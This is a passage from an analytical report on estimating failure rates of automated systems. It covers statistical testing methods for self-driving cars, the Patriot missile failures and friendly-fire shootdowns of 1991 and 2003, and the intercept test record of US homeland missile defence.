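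This works if the tester has chosen the right danger. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one scenario out of 2,000, and that the car also hits 1% of these pedestrians. The true rate is now six in a million. The half of the runs that the tester left as ordinary traffic will contain two or three such pedestrians, and about 97% of the time the car will hit none of them. The tester then reports one in a million, one-sixth of the true rate, with a small margin of error.

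Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by always mixing in a share of ordinary scenarios, as in the example, and by proving an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for a finite number of runs. If half the scenarios are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that must brake to avoid the car ahead. As the number of runs grew, their bound approached the true failure probability faster than a bound from plain counting.

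The guarantee takes many runs when failures are very rare, though. One term in its formula depends only on the number of runs, the confidence and the largest weight. For 95% confidence and a largest weight of 2, this term is about 17 divided by the number of runs, so a bound below one in a million takes at least 17 million runs, however well the tester targets likely failures. The rule of three gives a bound of one in a million after 3 million runs without a failure. Importance sampling can give a good estimate with far fewer runs, but proving that nothing was missed still takes millions.

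### Six stages of one in ten

Subset simulation does not require the tester to know in advance where the danger lies. It treats a rare failure as the last of several steps, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. For a failure rate of one in a million scenarios it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the assumed traffic, simulate them, and record the smallest gap between the car and anything else in each.
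2. Keep the 100 scenarios with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these 100 is the first threshold, and about one scenario in ten falls below it.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 scenarios until there are 1,000 again. Reject any change that takes the gap back above the threshold, and accept the others at rates that keep common kinds of traffic common. The result is a sample of the most dangerous tenth of all traffic.
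4. Keep the closest 100 of these, set a smaller threshold, and repeat. In the sixth set of 1,000, about 100 scenarios end in a crash.

The estimate is the product of the six shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Estimating the crash rate by generating new scenarios from earlier ones takes about 6,000 runs. The standard error is at best about 23% of the estimate, and larger in practice because each new scenario resembles the one it came from. Plain sampling would have a 0.6% chance of producing even one crash in 6,000 runs, and would need about 18 million runs to reach a 23% standard error.

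The saving matters because good simulators are slow. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a photorealistic simulator of a robot arm that took about 83 seconds per test. At that speed, 6,000 tests take under six days on one machine, and a million take more than two and a half years.

Subset simulation needs a warning sign that grows as a crash approaches, such as a shrinking gap. But a small change in the light could make the car's cameras miss a pedestrian and turn a comfortable pass into a collision, and by then the simulation's stages may have headed towards a different kind of crash. Autopilots can be erratic in this way. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available autopilots for consistency. An autopilot that passes a hard version of a test should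 also pass the easier versions, and one that completes a manoeuvre should be able to complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight failed to meet these conditions.

### The assumed traffic and the simulator

Both methods estimate the failure rate of a simulated car in assumed traffic. If hard braking happens once in 2,000 scenarios instead of the assumed once in 10,000, the true rate in the first example is five in a million, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. The tester has to estimate p(x) from records of real driving, which contain the least data on rare events.

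Simulator errors can go in either direction. Parashar and colleagues note that a scenario may look critical only because the simulator simplifies the physics, while one that looks safe may lead to a severe failure on the real machine. A danger that the simulator leaves out, such as low sun blinding a camera, adds nothing to the estimate. They run a limited number of tests on the real system (or a more faithful stand-in) and use the results to correct the simulator's predictions. With the same number of these tests, their method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives they tried, but it does not estimate how often failures occur.

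### Criticism of scenario-based testing

Most developers test the car on a catalogue of difficult scenarios, in simulation or on a closed track, rather than on a random sample. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that this practice has no rule for when to stop and leaves the remaining risk unknown. They accept that scenario tests can yield a failure rate if testers know how often each kind of scenario occurs on the road, but without those frequencies, testers cannot work out a crash rate even if the car passes every test. They also dispute that searching for difficult scenarios always improves safety faster than ordinary driving. The search may turn up many faults that would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, while ordinary driving finds the ones that would cause a failure every five years.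 Neither approach is better under all conditions in their model.

Li and colleagues add that many of the difficult scenarios are unfair. If another vehicle cuts in too close for the car to brake in time, any car will crash, so a good autopilot can fail the test. A bad autopilot can also pass easy scenarios, since a car that drives through a green light without changing speed may have ignored the light rather than judged it correctly. They conclude that nobody can yet obtain strong enough guarantees of an autopilot's essential properties, and they want developers to build autopilots that behave consistently so that a test in one situation is evidence about others.

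For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one established carmaker. Four of them proposed 12 open questions, and five rated the questions for importance and urgency on a scale of one to five. The two highest-rated questions, tied at 4.40, were how end-to-end systems change testing and how to argue that testing of these systems is complete. In an end-to-end system, a single trained model does the whole job from sensor input to driving. How to establish that a simulation is credible came next at 4.20, and how to reuse safety evidence after a software update scored 3.80.

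Song and colleagues then searched for research on the top two questions. They kept 17 of 1,389 papers. Only one dealt with completeness, and the other 16 offered ways to generate more critical scenarios. One of the 16, by Ji and colleagues, appears to use subset simulation, starting from recorded data on how cars follow one another. The sample is small and comes from a single company, but Zhao and colleagues complain of the same mismatch, with many tools for finding crashes and few for estimating how many remain.

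### Why these methods work less well in war

All of these estimates are valid only if p(x) stays fixed. He and colleagues distinguish conditions that do not depend on the system, such as the weather, from adversarial ones that respond to it. They propose assuming the worst case for adversarial conditions, within the limits of law and expert knowledge. Those limits are fairly tight on the road. Other drivers may be careless, and a few may try to provoke a driverless car, but traffic as a whole does not adapt to defeat one.

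An enemy can deliberately create the situations in which a system is most likely to fail. In the braking example, the car crashes in 1% of hard-braking scenarios, and its overall crash rate is one in a million only because hard braking is rare. An opponent who could cause hard braking every time would raise the rate to one in a hundred. Importance sampling also raises the share of dangerous scenarios on purpose, but the tester knows by how much and corrects for it. Before a war, nobody knows how often the enemy will manage to create each situation, so there is no p(x) from which to calculate the weights. Simulation can still estimate how a weapon would perform in each situation its testers have thought of.

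Car companies can also start small. According to eWeek, Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and its researchers published comparisons with human drivers after 7.1 million miles and again after 56.7 million. A serious fault in the early cars would have hurt few people, and the cars drove every mile in the same kind of traffic the larger fleet would meet. An army can introduce a weapon gradually too, but a small peacetime deployment faces no opponent, and an enemy with a countermeasure has good reason to save it until the weapon is in wide use.

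## Patriot missile batteries in the wars of 1991 and 2003

The US Army used its Patriot air-defence system in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and investigators published accounts of its failures in both. In 1991 one battery failed to engage an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In both wars, somebody in the Army or among its allies had seen signs of the problem beforehand.

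### How a battery picks its targets

According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), a Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers, and a battalion usually has six batteries under a common command centre. Two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens in the control station. Riggs, who reported for a Dallas television station after travelling with a Patriot unit, writes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that one soldier selects an object with a joystick to start identifying it, while the other, an officer, makes the decisions.

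The computer joins the radar echoes from one object into a track with an altitude, speed and direction. It compares the track with stored criteria and displays a symbol for the type that fits, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so the battery is its target. The system also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. If no answer comes, the track looks more like an enemy.

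*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the crew controls firing. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the process.

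Patriot's designers took its automatic logic from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where almost nothing in view would be friendly. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, so in 1991 crews switched it on. According to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*, Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described Patriot as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override". In Hawley's experience, Patriot is in practice fully automatic when its crew is badly trained.

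### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

The Army originally wanted Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. A battery would move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions and faced Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about Mach 5.

When the radar detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. Finding the object there confirms that it is a Scud, and the battery can fire. The computer calculates the predicted position from the object's speed and the time, and the error was in the time.

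The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. The program had to convert the count into seconds, and the computer could hold the result to only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tick added an error of a little under one ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was 0.34 seconds. A Scud covers about a mile a second, so by then the range gate was hundreds of metres from the missile.

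GAO published the clock error and the shift for a range of running times. The last column extends an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
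| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

A Patriot battery can no longer track a Scud once its range gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous operation. Alpha Battery, which protected the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived on 25 February 1991. The battery did not engage the missile, which hit an Army barracks.

The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli crews recorded data from their own Patriots, and the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their measurement on 11 February. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Nobody used the Israeli figure to work out when a battery would stop tracking, which takes one line of arithmetic. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long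 run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the Scud attack there.

This fault depended almost entirely on how long a battery had been running, so the number of engagements on record was of little use in estimating its failure rate. It could not cause a miss in the first few hours, and after about 20 hours it made one practically certain. Ten thousand simulated Scuds in short test runs would not have exposed the fault, but one at the end of a two-day run would have. Such a test is far shorter than the billions of hours that flight software needs, and the Army did run an endurance test after the war. Before the war, the designers had not included long continuous running in the operational profile. Extra batteries would not have helped if they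 had been running the same software for as long.

### How many Scuds did Patriot stop?

The dispute over the rest of Patriot's Gulf War record went on for years. The Army's project manager claimed success against 70% of the Iraqi Scuds. In April 1992, GAO officials told a congressional committee that the two main documents he relied on did not support this (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992). The Army revised its assessment, and GAO examined the new version in a September report, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). GAO found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close.

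Those figures leave Patriot's true success rate uncertain, and they do not show that it failed 91% of the time. The rate could be below 25%, because a Patriot that came close may have done nothing to the warhead. It could also be well above 25%, because a kill may not leave recoverable fragments. In a later summary, GAO wrote that Patriot had been less effective than first reported and that the data could not establish a success rate.

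Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, argued that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads and had not reduced the damage on the ground. He relied heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). The videos are crude evidence of how close a Patriot came to a Scud. American television cameras of the time recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud at Mach 5 moves about 56 metres between frames, so a camera would usually miss the moment of closest approach. The videos are better evidence of damage, because a warhead exploding on the ground is much easier to see. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Army's two studies and the MIT analysis eight years after the war.

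Patriot's failure rate in the 1991 war could not be measured reliably, partly because the Army did not collect the data. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders did not use the portable ones because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. Scuds also tended to break up in flight on their own, so wreckage and a dud warhead could be mistaken for signs of a hit. People disagreed about whether success meant destroying the warhead, deflecting it or reducing damage on the ground. The Army also changed the software six times during the war, so even perfect records would have mixed results from several versions.

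### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Patriot's missile-defence record was much better in 2003 than in 1991. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) called it a "substantial success". Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The task force counted eight definite intercepts and one probable, and no missile caused damage or casualties.

Nine successes in nine attempts are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 28% per missile, at 95% confidence, against missiles of the same kind. The newest interceptor, the PAC-3, made only two of the nine intercepts, according to the Arms Control Association, and two successes in two attempts are consistent with a miss rate of up to 78%. The targets were also easier than in 1991. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that none was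 a Scud and that Patriots could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The task force agreed that the Iraqi missiles were slower and did not break up, though it thought they were somewhat harder to intercept because of their short range and because the aim was to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

Late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March in Kuwait), a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's path as it began its descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power, a fault the cockpit did not necessarily display. The battery's crew had about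 a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody died in the attack. The task force says the battery was believed to be an enemy one. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) says the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says the pilot bombed a radar.

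On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that two batteries and their command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident". Hawley instead attributes the track to radar interference. In his account, there was no missile where the computer showed one, and the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found the F/A-18 nearby.

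An earlier safety measure contributed to the launch. After the Tornado, commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, so that crews could take a second look before firing. When the false track appeared, the officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, Hawley writes, but with the computer in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. The Army had in effect changed the system mid-war, as a software update would, and the new combination of settings had almost no record of its own.

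Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements (25%), and Hawley counts two in 11 (18%). The counts differ because Ding includes the incident involving an F-16, at which Patriot never fired. Both figures measure the share of engagements that were mistakes, not the failure rate per friendly aircraft, because they leave out the friendly aircraft that flew past safely.

### What a thousand test observations would have shown

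The task force compared 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties over 30 days with nine enemy missiles, and rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were in the field. If each had seen every sortie once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. The task force puts the possible number "in the millions".

Take one million observations as a cautious round number, purely for illustration. Two wrongful shootdowns then give a failure rate of two per million observations. The chance that a test with 1,000 observations of friendly aircraft would include at least one wrongful shootdown is

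1 − (1 − 0.000002)^1,000 ≈ 0.2%

A test would need about 1.5 million observations to have a 95% chance of showing at least one mistaken shootdown, more than the million the war itself supplied in this example. By the rule of three, 1,000 observations without one would show only that the rate was below about 0.3% per observation. That would still allow up to about 3,000 shootdowns in a million observations, far more than happened.

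The wartime figure is also imprecise, because two events are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an underlying average of about 0.2 to 7 in the same number of observations. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence, so crews could make this mistake for only about two of the four weeks. Counting only those weeks would roughly double the rate.

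This calculation treats every observation as equally dangerous, but some were more dangerous than others. Suppose, again for illustration, that one observation in 10,000 was of an aircraft with a dead transponder descending towards a battery, and that this group produced one of the two shootdowns. The rate within the group would then be one shootdown in 100 observations. Testers who staged 300 such approaches would have had a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Reproducing the F/A-18 shootdown would need a different test, with several radars close together tracking one aircraft. Such tests do not give the overall failure rate, but they can reveal these dangers before a war.

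### What the exercises had already shown

Exercises and tests had already revealed many of the Patriot's problems. The task force wrote that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed badly in many training exercises, and that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational testing had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army did not correct the problem or cover it in operator training. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, and he mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the Gulf War.

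The false missile tracks surfaced only shortly before the invasion. Riggs reports that a battery in Jordan had encountered them, and that the Army later regretted, in an internal report, that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. In Kuwait he watched a Raytheon employee burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. Riggs relies partly on unnamed sources for the later events, but he witnessed these scenes in Kuwait himself.

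He also refers to hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were 200, and each of the nine real missiles is counted as one track, fewer than one missile track in twenty was real. The Army had trained crews to trust the symbol on the screen, which makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when most missile symbols would be correct.

### Software, training or missing links

Central Command pointed to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

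The case against the software is strongest for the Tornado. Programmers had based the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, and the board thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat much more closely. Narrower criteria might have let through a type that intelligence had missed, the usual trade-off between missed threats and unintended engagements. Ding points to the way the Army buys software, in which contractors settle the design early and soldiers try it only at the end, when changes are expensive. That would explain why known faults survived until the war. It explains the false tracks less well, and Ding accepts that they would have been hard to foresee during development.

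The British board noted that the Army taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It also noted that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley blames rote drills and staff rotations that moved people on before they became expert. Ding doubts that better crews would have changed much, since they had so little time to overrule the computer and so little information to go on.

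Two episodes reported by Riggs suggest that human judgment could help when there was time. On the night White died, a battery about 100 miles further back received orders to launch at a second F/A-18, which its screens showed as a missile. Its officers held fire while they checked the flight data. The next day, 15 missile tracks appeared at once on the screens of the battery that had shot White down. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. But by then they knew the display could be wrong, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had not known.

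NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers violated standard launch procedures when they shot down the F/A-18, though the published summary gave no details. Central Command said that nobody would face discipline, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order to fire, because he did not abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the officer did what the Army had trained him to do.

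The second shortfall the task force identified was the lack of links between Patriot and other radars, such as those on AWACS surveillance aircraft and Aegis warships. The battery that shot down the Tornado was especially isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The British board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew.

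In the F/A-18 case, links between Patriot units made things worse. Two batteries and the command centre made the same mistake, much as separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. Ding explains that nearby Patriot radars following the same aircraft could produce false missile paths, so a second Patriot radar was poor confirmation of the first. A different kind of radar might have revealed the error. This supports the task force's call for links to other systems, but not the idea that more links within a Patriot battalion would have prevented the accident.

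The published evidence is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. Removing any one of several factors would probably have saved the Tornado, so dividing the blame by percentages would mean little. For the F/A-18, Riggs found that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working, 12 years after GAO described the same gap in the Gulf War. The accidents do show that the failure rate depended on the software, the crew, the radio links, the neighbouring radars and the aircraft's transponder together. A test of the software with working transponders and full communications would have estimated the failure rate of a safer system than the one in Kuwait.

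The task force recommended giving operators more control over firing. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system, but warns that crews who intervene too much could not cope with a large missile raid, the situation automatic mode is meant for. The task force expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. The Army has since added checks on firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. In 2017, Hawley wrote that operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades still produced such incidents, especially when events departed from the test script.

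## US homeland missile defence and its record of intercept tests

Investigators could count Patriot's failures in two wars. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD), which the Pentagon built to protect the United States from long-range nuclear missiles, has no wartime record because nobody has fired such a missile at the country. Evidence about it comes from 21 intercept tests between 1999 and 2023, ground tests and simulations.

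President George W. Bush wanted the system in service by 2004, mainly because of North Korea. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025) reports that the Pentagon exempted GMD from its usual rule of flying a weapon before buying it. Most of the interceptors went into service before any of the same design had hit a target in a test.

### From launch to collision

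An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range of more than 5,500 km, would take about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase, before falling through the atmosphere in less than a minute. GMD attacks during midcourse:

1. Infrared satellites detect the launch within about a minute, and their data direct radars to the missile.
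2. The radars track the warhead and everything travelling with it, and fire-control computers try to work out which object is the warhead.
3. Soldiers launch one or more interceptors. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* puts 40 of the 44 in Alaska and four in California.
4. Each interceptor's rocket releases a kill vehicle 1.4 metres long, with an infrared sensor and small thrusters.
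5. The kill vehicle's computer compares the objects in view with stored data on how the warhead should look, selects one and steers into its path. The collision does the damage.

People decide whether to launch, but the kill vehicle selects its target largely on its own, because it can receive little data from the ground after it separates. Its sensor detects objects as points about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Decoys are a serious problem at this stage. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) notes that a warhead in midcourse meets no air drag. A light balloon therefore keeps pace with a heavy warhead until both reach the atmosphere.

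### Twenty-one tests in 24 years

The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, lists the tests up to August 2021 and the causes of the failures in its *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021). The last row of the table is the December 2023 test, in which soldiers fired an upgraded interceptor at an intermediate-range missile, according to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*.

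| Date | Test | Result | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Oct 1999 | IFT-3 | Hit | A backup method found the target |
| 19 Jan 2000 | IFT-4 | Miss | Sensor cooling malfunctioned |
| 8 Jul 2000 | IFT-5 | Miss | Kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket |
| 14 Jul 2001 | IFT-6 | Hit | One decoy balloon |
| 3 Dec 2001 | IFT-7 | Hit | One decoy balloon |
| 15 Mar 2002 | IFT-8 | Hit | Three decoy balloons |
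| 14 Oct 2002 | IFT-9 | Hit | Details of decoys secret |
| 11 Dec 2002 | IFT-10 | Miss | Kill vehicle did not separate |
| 15 Dec 2004 | IFT-13c | Miss | Software problem prevented launch |
| 14 Feb 2005 | IFT-14 | Miss | Silo arm did not retract, so the launch aborted |
| 1 Sep 2006 | FTG-02 | Hit (disputed) | Glancing blow |
| 25 May 2007 | FTG-03 | No test | Target malfunctioned and no interceptor flew |
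| 28 Sep 2007 | FTG-03a | Hit | Repeat of FTG-03 |
| 5 Dec 2008 | FTG-05 | Hit | Target launched from Alaska |
| 31 Jan 2010 | FTG-06 | Miss | Kill vehicle and sensor problems |
| 15 Dec 2010 | FTG-06a | Miss | Guidance error in the final seconds |
| 5 Jul 2013 | FTG-07 | Miss | Kill vehicle did not separate |
| 22 Jun 2014 | FTG-06b | Hit | Retry of FTG-06a |
| 30 May 2017 | FTG-15 | Hit | ICBM-range target |
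| 25 Mar 2019 | FTG-11 | Hit | ICBM-range target, two interceptors |
| 11 Dec 2023 | FTG-12 | Hit | Intermediate-range target dropped from an aircraft |

Northrop Grumman, one of the contractors, called the 2023 test the programme's "final slated flight test". The *Missile Defense System (MDS)* chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025 lists no GMD intercept attempt that year. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an ICBM, and GMD simulated intercepting it.

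### What the testers arranged in advance

The testers chose conditions that favoured the interceptor. Only two of the tests used targets with the range of an ICBM. In several early tests the mock warhead broadcast its position. The American Physical Society found that in every successful test, the testers had picked a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky. An attacker could instead launch when the warhead would fly through the Earth's shadow.

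When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference. An enemy would try to remove that difference, for example by putting the warhead inside a balloon and releasing empty balloons around it. As of 2021, no flight test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. GMD has also never faced several attacking missiles at once, although a country with several missiles would have good reason to fire them together.

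Some of these limits are unavoidable. Safety rules forbid flying targets along the paths that real missiles would take, so the operational sensors cannot follow a test from start to finish as they would an attack. However, not everyone in a test knows the whole script. The crew that fired in May 2017, for example, knew that a test was coming but not exactly when. Peters, a supporter of missile defence, told Science News in *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* that no test can be a real battle test until somebody attacks.

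The agency also has reasons to prefer easy tests. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency sees successful tests as a way to tell hostile states that their missiles may not get through. When a reporter asked about the Society's criticism, an agency spokesperson pointed to successes in "operationally realistic scenarios", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). However, DOT&E writes that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be operationally realistic.

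DOT&E judges that GMD has demonstrated the ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided that all its supporting sensors are working. Its public assessment does not include a probability. The Society accepts that the system may offer some defence against such an attack, but expects its effectiveness in battle to be low and sees no prospect of a reliable defence against anything more sophisticated within 15 years. *The New York Times* reported in *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022) that the study's first version contained errors. The errors concerned a novel plan for shooting down missiles, not GMD's test record.

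The two assessments differ mainly about what an attacker would send, and less about the tests. Grego (2025), in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, argues that any country able to build a nuclear weapon and an ICBM could also build decoys or send several warheads at once. Grego co-chaired the Society's study and works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the programme. If she is right, nearly all of GMD's operational profile is untested, and the hit rate in tests puts no useful limit on the failure rate in an attack.

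### Counting the hits

Even under the easy conditions, the hit rate depends on how the tests are scored. The best-known figure, 12 hits in 21 tests (57%), counts FTG-03 as a failure, although no interceptor was launched. In FTG-02, the interceptor struck the target without destroying it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* reports that Michael Gilmore, then head of DOT&E, scored this test "a hit, but not a kill".

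The agency claimed 12 intercepts in 19 attempts by August 2021, but its list for those years contains 11 successful tests. It probably counted both interceptors in the 2019 test as hits but the test as one attempt. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) accordingly called the December 2023 success the 13th intercept. The intervals below use the exact binomial method.

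| Scoring | Hits | Tests | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTG-03 counts as a miss | 12 | 21 | 57% | 34% to 78% |
| FTG-03 left out | 12 | 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| FTG-03 left out, FTG-02 a miss | 11 | 20 | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| Agency's count, plus December 2023 | 13 | 20 | 65% | 41% to 85% |
| Production interceptors only | 7 | 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |

The hit rate varies by ten percentage points depending on how the tests are scored, but there are so few tests that the range of plausible rates is more than 40 points wide under any scoring.

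The last row raises the question of whether to pool the tests. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016), the ten tests from 1999 to 2005 used prototype and substitute parts and launched every interceptor from one Pacific atoll. Five of those ten tests were hits, compared with seven of the ten since. If prototype and production interceptors were equally good, chance alone would give the production group a lead at least this large about a third of the time, so the data cannot show whether the interceptors improved.

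Splitting the record further, by type of kill vehicle, leaves only a few tests in each group. The interceptors in service carry three types, and the Society notes that each has a different success rate in tests. The earliest production type hit in three tests out of four, and the first version of its successor in one out of three. The newest version hit its target in both 2017 and 2023, which is as little evidence as Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor provided in 2003. Pooling the results gives a narrower interval, but for the average across types, and each interceptor carries only one type.

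### The programme's case

The Missile Defense Agency argues that the old failures are weak evidence about today's interceptors because engineers found and fixed the causes. In a memo of 16 October 2025, which Senator Markey's office quotes from a Bloomberg report, the agency claimed a "100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Grego replies that the previous decade contained only three tests. Including the June 2014 hit, the last four tests all succeeded. An interceptor that still hit only 57% of the time would have about a one in nine chance of hitting four times in a row, and four tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate per test.

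An older version of the argument separates the rocket from the final approach. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who once led the agency, told Congress that the test record showed that hitting a warhead directly would work, and that many failures had other causes. The Union of Concerned Scientists examined and disputed this argument. The record gives it some support, because in five of the eight misses the interceptor never launched or its kill vehicle never separated. Of the 15 kill vehicles that did separate, 12 (80%) hit. But a defender needs both steps to work, so the overall success rate is still 15/20 × 12/15, or 60%.

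Fixes have also been less permanent than the argument requires. Kill vehicles failed to separate in 2000, 2002 and 2013. The Society counts seven major attempts to repair the kill vehicle in 15 years, the last of which the Pentagon cancelled in 2019. After three consecutive misses, Congress demanded a plan to correct the problems. The Pentagon delivered it seven months late, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, GAO found that it lacked the detail Congress needed to judge the programme.

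The agency also uses flight-test data in models that simulate attacks it cannot stage. As with the F-35 simulator, the real flights cover only part of what the models must predict. DOT&E reports that independent reviewers are accrediting the agency's models faster than before, but that significant gaps remain, including in the models of debris after an interception. The agency stopped funding a simulation of the whole missile-defence system in fiscal year 2024 and did not resume funding it in 2025. DOT&E considers a full assessment impossible without such a simulation.

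More testing could establish a modest hit rate. An interceptor would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it hits at least 90% of the time, and those tests would cost roughly $6 billion to $9 billion. At GMD's past pace of 20 tests in 25 years, they would take about 36 years. Collins (2026), the agency's director, told a House subcommittee in April that a new strategy would provide test opportunities at least every quarter. If each one included a launch of the same interceptor, 29 launches would take about seven years.

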